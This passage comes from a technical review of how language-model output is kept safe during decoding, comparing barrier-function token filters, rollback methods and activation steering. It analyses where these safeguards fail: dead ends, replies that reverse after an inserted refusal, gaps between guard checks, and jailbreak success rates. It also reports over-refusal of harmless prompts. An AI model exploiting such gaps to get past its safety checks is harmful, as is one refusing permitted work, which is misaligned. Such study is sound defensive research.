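| Mean closest approach to h = 0 | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials with h below zero | 0% | 0% |
| Root-mean-square input | 0.43 | 24.2 |
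| Trials with h below zero, disturbance up to 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Trials with h below zero, disturbance up to 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

The larger clearance isn't surprising, since only the new filter had a target of 0.3. A fairer comparison would also give the ordinary second-order barrier a margin, for instance by lowering its toxicity threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Having fewer failures at a disturbance of 0.10 is better evidence that clearance is useful, but most of this advantage disappears at a disturbance of 0.20.

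This required an input about 56 times as large. On a circle of radius 1, a speed of 24.2 is almost four full turns per unit of time. Singh and colleagues expect most of the extra input to occur when clearance is low. Another possible cause is that the filter divides by the first token's influence on q, so its corrections grow without limit as that influence approaches zero.

The paper's check for states where the controller has no influence is too weak. It tests whether the determinant of a matrix is nonzero. The matrix describes how moving the first token changes the last token's attention update. Suppose the two tokens are at right angles, attention is uniform, and the weights pass vectors on unchanged. The determinant is then positive, so the state passes the check. But moving the first token along the circle pushes the last one straight towards or away from the centre, and normalisation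 cancels this push, so the controller has no influence at that state.

### Why separate layers lose the guarantee

In two of the 150 trials (1.3%), h fell below the margin of 0.1 even without a disturbance. The theorem rules this out for a controller that updates its input continuously, but the program holds each input for a short interval, so the condition can fail between updates. Near the margin, the required input changes steeply with h, so an outdated input can be badly wrong. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of the two breaches, but they didn't repeat the simulation with shorter intervals to check.

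*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* gives margins that restore the guarantee for machines. The least conservative one with a simple formula is half the sampling interval times a bound on the second derivative of h. Singh and colleagues expect a similar correction to work for their filter but leave its derivation to future work.

Such a correction would be enough for the simulation, where the tokens obey a differential equation between updates. A real transformer has no states between its layers, and the continuous equation only approximates it. The interval between updates is one layer, which an engineer can't shorten without changing the model. A guarantee for a real model would have to limit the change in h from one layer to the next, as the discrete-time condition does from one token to the next.

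The controller would also have to allow for a delay. In the layer-by-layer equations of Silvestre and colleagues, an input at one layer moves the first token at the next layer and affects the last token one layer after that. In the model that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, a typical middle layer turned the hidden state by about 26 degrees. In the circle example, a last token 40 degrees from the safe direction has h = 0.27. If the next layer turned it 26 degrees the wrong way, h would fall to about −0.09 before a new input could have any effect. Real hidden states have many more dimensions, so most turns would probably change h less. But the last layer turns them by almost 90 degrees, and the controller must choose its final useful input before it can observe the state that enters that layer.

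The model also simplifies normalisation by rescaling every hidden state after each layer, which keeps the states on the ellipsoid. Many current language models normalise only the copy that a layer computes with, so the hidden states passed between layers can change length. Liu and colleagues found large changes in length at the first and last layers.

Singh and colleagues list finite numerical precision and random sampling among the other omissions. Sampling matters because the barrier evaluates the predicted next token, but the program may draw a different one. Even if the program always takes the predicted token, the guarantee covers only one pass through the layers. The next pass starts from a longer text with a new toxicity function, and both h and q must meet their starting conditions again. Neither paper shows that if one pass ends safely, the next will meet those conditions.

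Silvestre and colleagues expect only a modest increase in computation because the condition is linear in u. However, language models usually store the results for earlier positions and reuse them for each new token to save time. Every later position depends on the first token, so steering that token differently in each pass invalidates the stored results. To add one token to a 500-token text, the model would have to recompute all 500 positions.

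## When no token satisfies the condition

Suppose an unfinished text reads "My neighbour is a complete", and the barrier is 0.5 minus the text's toxicity. The words so far are fairly harmless, so the barrier value might be 0.3, which puts the text in the safe set. But the model gives 95% of its probability to "idiot", "moron", "liar" and "fool", and each of them would push the barrier value below zero.

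A longer search would find "stranger", perhaps at 1%. At γ = 0, it is probably rare for every token in the vocabulary to fail, because a sentence can change direction in so many ways. This becomes more likely as γ rises. This barrier can never exceed 0.5, so at γ = 1 a text that scores 0.48 needs a next score between 0.48 and 0.5, and every ordinary word may score slightly below 0.48.

A control barrier function must allow at least one next step from every safe state, so h does not qualify if even one safe state has no allowed next token. Miyaoka and Inoue state this requirement for machines but not for text, so their guarantee of desirable text holds only if generation never reaches such a dead end.

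### A search loop without an exit

CBF-LLM searches the token list until it finds 30 tokens that satisfy the condition, so it gets stuck even in a state with 29 allowed tokens. The algorithm doesn't specify what to do when it reaches the end of the list, and the block version never stops if no block can satisfy the condition.

Even at γ = 1, the filter in the experiments scored only about 380 candidates per generated token, a small fraction of Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. Judging by the reported times, each extra candidate took about 1.2 milliseconds, so scoring the whole vocabulary would take about two and a half minutes for a single step. In practice, an operator would have to stop the search long before confirming that no token satisfies the condition.

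The probabilistic relaxations don't help here. If the sampled token must pass with probability δ, some token still has to pass. The average rule fails too, because the average score can't be higher than the highest score.

A token filter can only choose from a finite list, so there may be no token that satisfies the condition. A controller that adjusts hidden states, such as the barrier Lyapunov filter of Singh and colleagues, can make as large an adjustment as it needs unless the first token has no influence at that state.

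### Why an exact value function leaves a way forward

If V is exactly the unmodified model's probability of finishing the text safely, some token satisfies the condition at every point in the safe set. The current value of V is the average of its next values, and an average can't be higher than all of its terms, so at least one possible token keeps V from falling. With h = V − c, that token meets the barrier condition for every γ from 0 to 1.

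The averaging identity also shows how much probability the allowed tokens have. Let τ = c + γ(V(x) − c) be the lowest permitted next value, and let A be the total probability of the tokens that reach it. Their values are at most 1, and all other values are below τ, so V(x) ≤ A + (1 − A)τ. Rearranging gives

A ≥ (V(x) − τ) / (1 − τ).

With V(x) = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the allowed tokens together have at least 60% of the probability at γ = 0, 43% at γ = 0.5 and 13% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 this lower bound is zero. An allowed token still exists, but it may be extremely improbable.

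Einbinder and colleagues assume that every text their filter can reach has an allowed next token, and they call this assumption mild when c is not too large. With an exact V, they need to assume it only for the first token, because every token the filter accepts leads to a text with V ≥ c, and their proof shows that such a text has an allowed next token.

### How short lists and errors bring dead ends back

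The proof guarantees that an allowed token exists, but a filter with a limited search may miss it. At V(x) = 0.51, c = 0.5 and γ = 0, the allowed tokens may have only about 2% of the probability. The chance that 40 independent draws all miss them is then 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A filter that tests only the most probable tokens may miss them every time.

Estimation errors can make even a complete search fail. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and lead to true values of 0.6 and 0.5, so the current value is 0.55. If the estimate is right for the current text but 0.12 too low for both continuations, their estimated values are 0.48 and 0.38, and both fail at c = 0.5. Errors of this size are plausible, given how poorly calibrated Einbinder and colleagues' probes were.

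If every estimate is within η of the true value, a filter can guarantee that at least one token passes by letting the estimate fall by up to 2η at each step. The token that keeps the true value from falling always passes this weaker test. But the permitted falls add up, so with η = 0.02, the estimate can drop from 0.9 to 0.5 in ten tokens.

Einbinder and colleagues measured how often all the candidates failed the condition. The rates and their standard errors are consistent with samples of 200 replies, so each rate is probably the share of replies in which this happened at least once. The rate was below 10% in every setting except the most aggressive one on HH-RLHF, which allowed the filter to disturb up to 85% of safe replies. There it was 70% with 10 candidates per token and 71.5% with 80.

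Searching longer therefore made no difference, which may be partly because repeated draws often return the same token. If one token has a probability of 99.9%, 80 draws have only an 8% chance of producing any other. With an exact V, choosing that token could hardly change the value, because the current value is an average over possible next tokens and this one accounts for almost all of it. With an estimated V, the same token can drop the value below the threshold even though there is almost no chance of drawing another.

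### Relaxing the rule

Einbinder and colleagues fall back on the candidate with the highest estimate, which did not visibly reduce harmlessness on HH-RLHF. With 40 candidates, 68% of replies needed the fallback at the strictest setting and 9.5% at the next strictest, but 96% of replies were harmless at both. A token that narrowly misses a very strict threshold may still be quite safe.

The effect of relaxing the rule depends on how far the score falls. Suppose h(x) = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, so the next score must be at least 0.16, but the best candidate scores 0.12. Lowering γ to 0.6 for this step admits that candidate, which reduces the margin but keeps the text in the safe set and so preserves forward invariance.

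If the best candidate scores −0.05, no γ from 0 to 1 admits it. Choosing it ends the guarantee that the text stays in the safe set, and later tokens can at best bring the text back into that set. A filter should therefore lower γ before it accepts a negative score, and record separately when it does each.

### Ending the text

The simplest way to avoid a negative score is to end the text. If the classifier ignores the end-of-text marker, adding the marker leaves h unchanged, and h(x) ≥ γh(x) holds for every text in the safe set. Stopping is then always allowed, so any such classifier trivially meets the definition of a control barrier function. A value function V, however, is 0 or 1 once the text is complete, so the marker passes only if the text is safe as it stands.

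A reply that stops halfway can be useless or misleading. "You can take these two medicines together" is dangerous advice if the next words would have been "only if your doctor agrees", and a toxicity score would not detect the missing condition. For an AI agent that acts in the world, stopping may itself be unsafe, for example if the agent is driving a car on a motorway and stops sending commands. *From Refusal to Recovery* uses control theory to replace an agent's risky outputs with safe ones instead of blocking them, and tests this in simulated driving and e-commerce.

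### Inserting a refusal

A prepared refusal at least gives the user a complete answer. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) inserts one at the start of a reply. The method pairs the prompt with the replies "Sure" and "Sorry" and computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make each reply more likely (the gradient). It then compares both gradients with those from a few known unsafe prompts. If both are similar enough, it inserts one or two refusal tokens, such as the opening of "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there.

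The table compares this method with GradSafe, an earlier detector that uses only "Sure". False alarms are harmless prompts that a detector flags.

| Test set | False alarms, GradSafe | False alarms, new method | Attacks missed, GradSafe | Attacks missed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 1.55% | 2.54% | 33.60% | 27.32% |
| XSTest | 7.11% | 3.33% | 5.00% | 9.00% |
| AdvBench | no harmless prompts | no harmless prompts | 0.77% | 0.19% |

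The 52% reduction in false alarms reported in the abstract matches only the XSTest results, where the new method also missed more attacks. On ToxicChat, false alarms rose. The paper's separate results for five models show higher false-alarm rates on ToxicChat, between 7.4% and 15.2%. The flagged questions included "How do I whittle a knife?" and how to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. The check adds only 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token.

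The guarantee covers only the inserted tokens, and only for prompts that the detector flags. Chiniya and colleagues count refusals by searching the reply for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't", so they would still count a reply as a refusal if it opened with the inserted words and then complied. Einbinder and colleagues give an example of such a reversal, in which a filtered reply called a crack pipe "illegal and highly unethical" and then began to explain how people construct one.

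Chiniya and colleagues decide before the reply begins, so their method doesn't deal with later points where no token satisfies the condition. A barrier filter could insert a refusal there, but the refusal has to pass the filter's own test. "Sorry, I can't help with that" would probably pass a toxicity barrier but fail Miyaoka and Inoue's sentiment barrier, which counts everything that isn't positive as unsafe.

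A filter could rule out dead ends by accepting a candidate token only if a fixed refusal and the end-of-text marker could follow it, with every token of that ending meeting the barrier condition. If the prompt passes the same check, every accepted text would have an allowed next step, as the definition requires. With a refusal of five tokens plus the marker, the filter would need to compute up to seven scores per candidate instead of one.

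### Deleting tokens and trying again

When no token satisfies the condition, the program can delete some of the text and try again instead of abandoning the reply. V(x) is the probability that the unmodified model finishes safely from text x. Suppose V is 0.95 at the prompt and 0.3 after "Sure, here is how to rob the shop:". If the program deletes only the words after the colon and restarts the unmodified model there, 30% of attempts will succeed. If it returns to the prompt, 95% will. The choice of restart point can therefore matter more than the number of attempts.

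*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deletes a fixed number of tokens. The program holds the newest 40 tokens in a buffer that the user can't see. After every 20 new tokens, a separate safety classifier checks the whole reply, including the hidden part. If it finds the reply unsafe, the program deletes the buffer, restores the model's stored computations to the point where the buffer began, and fills the buffer again. It makes at most five attempts.

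To fill the buffer, the program gives the model the user's request and the model's own unsafe reply, and prompts it to write a short self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The self-criticism becomes part of the reply, and the model continues from it. Hu and colleagues tested this on BeaverTails with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured quality as how often GPT-4o preferred the reply to one of its own, and the wait as the average number of tokens for which the user sees no new text.

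| How the program refills the buffer | Harmful replies | Quality | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Fixed opening phrase, then ordinary sampling | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Self-criticism without the fixed phrase | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Self-criticism with the fixed phrase | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Without intervention, 12.28% of replies in the pilot study were harmful. Deletion with ordinary sampling thus prevented fewer than one in five harmful replies. If the guard had caught every harmful reply and the five attempts were independent, each attempt would have succeeded only about 4% of the time. The text before the buffer had probably committed the model to a harmful answer, though some replies may have remained harmful because the guard missed them.

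The fixed phrase alone accounts for about 70% of the further improvement from 10.06% to 4.53%. Much of *CARE*'s benefit therefore seems to come from inserting something close to a refusal in place of the deleted text.

Deleting more tokens also reduced the harmful rate more than retrying more often. With a buffer of 20 tokens and up to 28 retries, the rate levelled off at about 4.5%. With a single retry and buffers of up to 60 tokens, it fell to about 1%, with an average wait of about 120 tokens. At that setting, the program must have refilled about one buffer per reply on average. Since the unmodified model answered most prompts safely, the guard may have interrupted many harmless replies.

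The alarm helps limit the damage from strong steering. Hu and colleagues also tried contrastive decoding, which subtracts a scaled copy of an uncensored model's logits from the main model's logits. When they applied it at full strength to every token, 6.55% of replies were harmful and quality fell almost to zero. When they used it only to refill deleted buffers, 4.57% were harmful and quality was 49.63. Another variant deleted once, then applied contrastive decoding to the rest of the reply without checking the later text. It was faster than repeated checks and lowered the harmful rate to 3.54%, but quality also fell, to 45.41.

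### Choosing where to return

Deleting a fixed buffer may cut a sentence in half or stop short of the harmful turn. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) deletes whole claims instead. It treats a claim as finished when the probability of a full stop, a line break or a similar token exceeds a threshold and the claim has reached a minimum length. A guard model then scores the text. The program keeps the latest claim only if the guard's score for "safe" exceeds its highest score for any kind of harm by more than a margin α_b. Otherwise, it deletes the claim and writes another.

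Kang and colleagues describe α_b = 1 as strict enforcement. But if the scores lie between 0 and 1, their difference can't exceed 1, so no claim would pass at this setting and generation would reach a dead end. If generation stalls for too long, the program disturbs the model's stored computations to produce more varied text, for instance by adding random noise.

The paper's theorem states that, without this added disturbance, the method reproduces the model's own distribution restricted to texts that the guard accepts. The theorem assumes that at least one acceptable text exists and that any text with an unsafe beginning is unsafe as a whole. The second assumption excludes replies that quote a dangerous myth and then correct it.

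Even under these assumptions, the theorem does not hold for the algorithm as written. Suppose the model opens with claim A or claim B, each half the time, and both pass. The next claim passes 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. In the theorem's restricted distribution, 90% of texts begin with A. But the algorithm retries only the second claim, so half of its texts begin with B. If nothing acceptable can follow B, the algorithm never finishes those texts, even though acceptable texts that begin with A exist. Returning to the prompt after every alarm would produce the restricted distribution, and with the 90% and 10% pass rates it would take two attempts on average.

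On prompts with adversarial endings, the method took about 7 seconds per reply, or under 5 when the guard model reused its earlier computations. Generating ten replies and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds and had a higher average risk. Kang and colleagues also derive a high-probability upper limit on risk from calibration data, and every configuration they certified for a risk of 0.10 stayed below that level. Both risk figures are the guard model's scores, so they don't cover harm that it fails to recognise.

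Going back one claim can still leave the harmful turn in place. *RBCBF*, a method from ICML 2026, treats a violation as the result of risk that has built up along the text. It uses this build-up to choose the return point, then changes the next-token distribution to satisfy several rules at once. In the robbery example, a good return point would be before "Sure", even if the violation was detected much later. Changing the distribution after the return matters too, because an unmodified model may write the same opening again. The abstract reports fewer harmful replies than earlier rollback methods under jailbreak-style prompts, and substantially fewer repeated violations, but gives no figures.

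### What deletion does to the guarantee

The induction proof assumes that each step adds a token, but the bound h(xₖ) ≥ γᵏh(x₀) can still hold after the program deletes tokens. If every token in the finished text met the barrier condition when the program added it, the proof applies to that text from the prompt onward, regardless of any tokens the program deleted.

This argument doesn't cover *CARE* or *C-SafeGen*. Their guards check the text only at intervals, so it can become unsafe between checks. Such a system can guarantee at most that the user never sees text the guard has rejected, and *CARE* needs another rule for when its last attempt fails.

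Deleting tokens and trying again also doesn't guarantee that the program finishes, since it may make the same choice again. The program can prevent this by recording each token that led to a dead end and excluding it after the same prefix. If every token at one position fails, it goes back another position. With a finite vocabulary and a fixed maximum length, this search either finds an allowed text or proves that none exists. But the proof could take an impractical number of steps, so a real system still needs a limit and a fallback.

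Many chatbots display text as they generate it, so a user may read a passage before the program deletes it from the model's context. *CARE* avoids this only for tokens still hidden in its buffer. If the guard detects a harmful passage 60 tokens after it began, a 40-token buffer has already released the first 20. To delete whole claims before users see them, the program must hold back each claim until the guard has checked it.

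tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), an engineering blog post, describes the choice of chunk size as a trade-off. Larger chunks give the checker more context but expose more text when a violation gets through, while smaller ones appear sooner but are harder to judge. The post also suggests removing the offending passage from the screen and telling the user. If a method can return to any earlier point, the operator must either hide the whole reply until it is finished or accept such visible corrections. Neither a correction nor a barrier condition can take back instructions that the user has already copied.

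## How tokens, logits and activations compare as control inputs

A safety mechanism can override the choice of token, change the logits before sampling, or edit the activations that produce the logits. The table compares these control inputs on four questions.

| Question | Token | Logits or probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller predict the effect? | Yes, it knows the new text exactly | It knows the new probabilities but not which token the program will draw | Only by running the remaining layers |
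| What can the input reach? | Any token that the search finds | In principle any distribution, in practice a tilt of the model's own | Large shifts in what the model offers, on harmless requests too |
| What access does it need? | Candidate tokens and a score | Logits or probabilities, and a score | Hidden states that it can read and overwrite, and usually gradients |
| What does it cost per token? | One score per candidate | One score per candidate, or a table lookup | One small network |

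### Predicting the effect

A token filter knows exactly what text each candidate would produce, so the only uncertainty is in the score.

Adding a number δ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^δ, at temperature 1. An, Park and colleagues (2026) use this in a method called SWAI, described in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. They build a table of token scores by comparing how often each token occurs in example texts with a desired property, such as politeness, and in texts without it. At each step, SWAI takes the model's most probable tokens, finds those with the highest table scores, and adds δ to their logits. At δ = 1.5, the best value in their reading-level test, this would raise the combined probability of the favoured tokens from, for example, 20% to about 53%. The shift can be calculated exactly, but the next token is still chosen at random. The table also ignores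 context, so "bad" has the same score after "not" as anywhere else. Checking a barrier condition would still require scoring each candidate token in its context.

The calculation is simple for hidden states only at the last layer, where the linear map that Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe turns any change to the state into a known change in every logit. BarrierSteer corrects the hidden state at layer 20. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so about a dozen more layers transform the correction before it reaches the logits. A program could run those layers and check the new probabilities before drawing a token, but BarrierSteer doesn't include this check.

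Correcting a hidden state also affects later tokens. The layers above the correction compute their keys and values for that position from the corrected state, and later tokens use them through attention. Adjusting the logits affects later tokens only through the choice of token, which the model then processes as it would any other.

### What each input can reach

The softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability, so a token filter with an unlimited search could produce any text, but a short search rarely reaches improbable tokens.

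Reweighting token probabilities by exp(λV), with the value V between 0 and 1, can change the relative odds of two tokens by a factor of at most e^λ. Suppose a harmful token has a probability of 99.9% and a safe one has 0.1%. At λ = 2, the safe token's probability rises to at most 0.7%. At λ = 10, it can reach about 96%, but a λ that large also distorts choices between harmless tokens.

Edits to hidden states can produce continuations to which the unedited model gave very little probability. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of steering methods, cites studies in which such edits reliably controlled refusal and reproduced behaviours that reinforcement learning had induced. However, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which prompting and fine-tuning restored alignment better than steering did.

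At a single step, a controller that sets each logit separately can produce more next-token distributions than one that edits a hidden state, including all of those the edit can produce. In Qwen2-1.5B, for example, a hidden state has 1,536 coordinates, while the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. Hidden states have a practical advantage, though, because one direction can represent something like refusal, and the upper layers turn a change along it into suitable changes to all the logits. A logit controller would have to work out those changes from token scores.

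The same leverage can harm ordinary use. The paper that introduced BarrierSteer, *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), also tested directional ablation, which removes one fixed direction from the hidden state at every token, whether or not the request is harmful. On Gemma-2-9B, ablation cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 70% to 32%, while BarrierSteer cut it to 53%. But ablation also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 74% to 50% and the instruction-following score from 66 to 33, and it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 28% to 43%. BarrierSteer avoided most of this damage on Gemma because it intervenes only when a barrier is negative.

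SWAI changes only tokens that the model already finds plausible, which limits both its influence on the output and its side effects. In one test where the target was toxic text, it made Llama 3.1 8B write such text 38% of the time, compared with 0.5% for prompting. On politeness, it produced the intended tone in 77% of cases, compared with 57% for prompting, but perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 18.6 to 25.9.

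### What access each input needs

Companies that sell API access to a model usually keep its weights and hidden states private, so a customer's options depend on what the API returns and accepts.

| What the interface provides | What a customer can do |
|---|---|
| Finished replies only | Generate several replies and keep one that passes |
| Continuation of an unfinished reply, with a length limit | Draw a token or a block, test it, and draw again if it fails |
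| Probabilities of the few most likely tokens as well | Run CBF-LLM's sorted search within that list |
| Logit adjustments that stay fixed for a whole request | Favour or discourage chosen tokens regardless of context |
| Hidden states that the customer can read and overwrite | Use probes and activation steering |

A customer who can't see any probabilities can still draw and test one token at a time, but every request has to include the whole text so far. For a 200-token reply to a 500-token prompt, the requests contain about 120,000 tokens in total, even if every draw passes. Drawing 20 tokens per request reduces the total to about 5,900, but the filter checks the text only at the end of each block.

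The source of the score can matter as much as the control input. Value-filtered decoding acts on tokens, but Einbinder and colleagues compute its score from the model's hidden states, so a customer without access to those states can't use their version. BarrierSteer has to overwrite hidden states, but it needs gradients only from its own small networks. Singh and colleagues' first-token filter needs derivatives of the safety score and of the model's layers. An engineer who can only query the safety classifier must first train a differentiable imitation of it.

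Barriers on hidden states also have to be trained separately for each model, which is quick for someone who has the weights. Tran and colleagues report that collecting the hidden states took 15 to 60 minutes per training run, depending on the model, and training the barriers took another 2 to 10 minutes. Unlike a value function, a toxicity classifier for text works with any model without retraining.

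### Counting classifier calls

CBF-LLM accepts K candidates for every token it writes and also scores each candidate it rejects. For N new tokens and R rejections in total,

classifier calls = K × N + R.

After the first step, scoring the current text needs no extra call, because the filter already scored it when its latest token was a candidate. With K = 30 and N = 30, the accepted candidates require 900 calls. Adding the rejections that Miyaoka and Inoue report brings the total to 1,268 calls for the blocklist (about 42 per new token), 1,475 at γ = 0.8 and 11,400 at γ = 1. If the tokens that pass held 90% of the probability at each step, drawing and testing one candidate at a time would take about 33 calls for the whole text.

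Each call also takes more compute as the text grows. RoBERTa processes each token using the text on both sides of it, so adding a token changes the results throughout the text, and the model must process the full text again for each candidate. At 42 candidates per token, adding 30 tokens to a five-token opening means processing about 26,000 token positions. Adding 500 tokens means processing about 5.4 million, which is 208 times as many for a continuation 17 times as long. A classifier that works from left to right could store its results for the shared text and process only one new position per candidate, or about 21,000 positions for the 500 tokens.

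Batching, or processing many candidates in parallel, reduces the delay. When Einbinder and colleagues raised the maximum number of candidates from 10 to 80 on HH-RLHF, the speed fell by about 5% at their mildest setting (from 70.0 to 66.7 tokens per second) and by about 18% at their most aggressive one (from 48.8 to 40.0). The language model itself must process each candidate to score it, but the work for an accepted token can be reused, because the model has to process that token anyway before predicting the next one.

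BarrierSteer evaluates its barriers on a hidden state that the model has already computed, without scoring candidates, so the evaluation time does not grow with the length of the text. Correcting a token took 2.40 milliseconds, of which 2.21 went to evaluating four networks and their combined gradient and 0.14 to calculating the correction. Reducing the networks from 23.6 million parameters to 0.8 million lowered the total time only to 1.28 milliseconds. In a separate test, increasing the number of barriers from 4 to 60 raised the time from 1.27 to 8.84 milliseconds with the merged barrier, and from 25 to 275 milliseconds with the quadratic program.

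A system could run a probe at every token and a text classifier, which takes more compute, only when the probe indicates high risk. If the probe flagged 5% of tokens, the average would fall from 42 classifier calls per token to about two. However, the filter would enforce the barrier condition only at flagged tokens, so the classifier could not catch a harmful turn that the probe missed.

A separate classifier may also split text into tokens differently from the model that writes it, so the filter must convert each candidate back to text, which may end in the middle of a word. If the writing model splits "hellebore", a garden plant, after "hell", a toxicity classifier may reject the fragment. Scoring only at the ends of words would avoid this, but the guarantee would hold only at those points. Two of the samples that Miyaoka and Inoue print contain broken words, "manu" and "detracto's". Scoring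 in the middle of words may have caused this, as may the long list of improbable candidates. A probe on the writing model's hidden states avoids the mismatch between tokenisers, though it can still misclassify an unfinished word.

### Why the published figures do not rank the inputs

Most published comparisons are between methods that use the same control input or nearly the same one. Einbinder and colleagues compared removing tokens with reweighting them, using the same model, score and judge. An and colleagues compared SWAI with prompting and two other logit methods. Tran and colleagues compared BarrierSteer with other activation methods, a prompt reminder and fine-tuning, but not with a token filter.

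Two studies compare different types of control input. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* tested both probabilities and hidden states, but its goal was to match desired labels, not to prevent harm. The SaP paper compared steering with forcing the token "Sorry", but these methods differ in strength as well as input, since steering is a gentle correction and forcing "Sorry" is an outright refusal.

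Across the main papers, almost everything differs:

| Work | Input | Models | Goal | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue | tokens | Llama 3 8B | positive sentiment | GPT-5-mini |
| Einbinder and colleagues | tokens, probabilities | Mistral-7B and two others | harmless replies | Llama-3.1-8B |
| An and colleagues | logits | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B | reading level, politeness, toxicity | GPT-4o |
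| Tran and colleagues | hidden states | four models from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | resistance to attack | HarmBench classifier |

On Ministral-8B, BarrierSteer reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 51% to 0.8%. On HH-RLHF, value-filtered decoding reduced the share of harmful replies from 16% to 4%. The larger reduction does not show that hidden states are the better input, because BarrierSteer was tested on prompts designed to break the model and value-filtered decoding was tested on a general collection of prompts.

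Timings have the same problem. CBF-LLM's blocklist added about 27 milliseconds to each token, or 24% of the unfiltered model's 114 milliseconds. Einbinder and colleagues' program generated about 70 tokens per second, or one every 14 milliseconds. Adding 27 milliseconds to each of those tokens would nearly triple the generation time.

The usual measures can also miss damage to the text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* cites an evaluation on 17 safety datasets that didn't check whether the steered text was coherent. It adds that nearly all steering evaluations use single-turn prompts, so they can't show whether an intervention disrupts a longer conversation.

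### An experiment that could rank them

A fair test would use one open model and one score for all three inputs. A probe that estimates the value function from hidden states, trained once on replies from that model, would work as the score. A program can use it to test tokens, reweight them, or find a direction in which to correct the hidden state.

They would then match the strength of the interventions. They could tune each method to the same average KL divergence per token from the unmodified model, and repeat this at several levels. For the activation method, measuring this divergence requires running a second, unsteered copy of the model on the same text, because the steered copy's stored results still reflect earlier corrections. In a second comparison, they could instead tune each method to change the same share of replies that were already safe.

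A judge other than the probe should score the results, because correcting a hidden state raises the probe's score by design, even if the text does not improve. This judge should be checked against human ratings, assess only the finished text, and score harm, helpfulness and coherence separately. The prompts should include harmless requests, conversations of several turns, and adaptive attacks with the same number of attempts against each method. A baseline that refuses whenever the probe is triggered would show whether controlling tokens, logits or activations works better than stopping.

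The test would also need more prompts than the studies so far have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 6% harmful replies at the 5% significance level, it would need about 1,900 prompts per method, or somewhat fewer if every method answered the same prompts. Einbinder and colleagues averaged their main results across 500 prompts. Repeating the token test with a text classifier in place of the probe would then separate the effect of the control input from the effect of a score based on hidden states.
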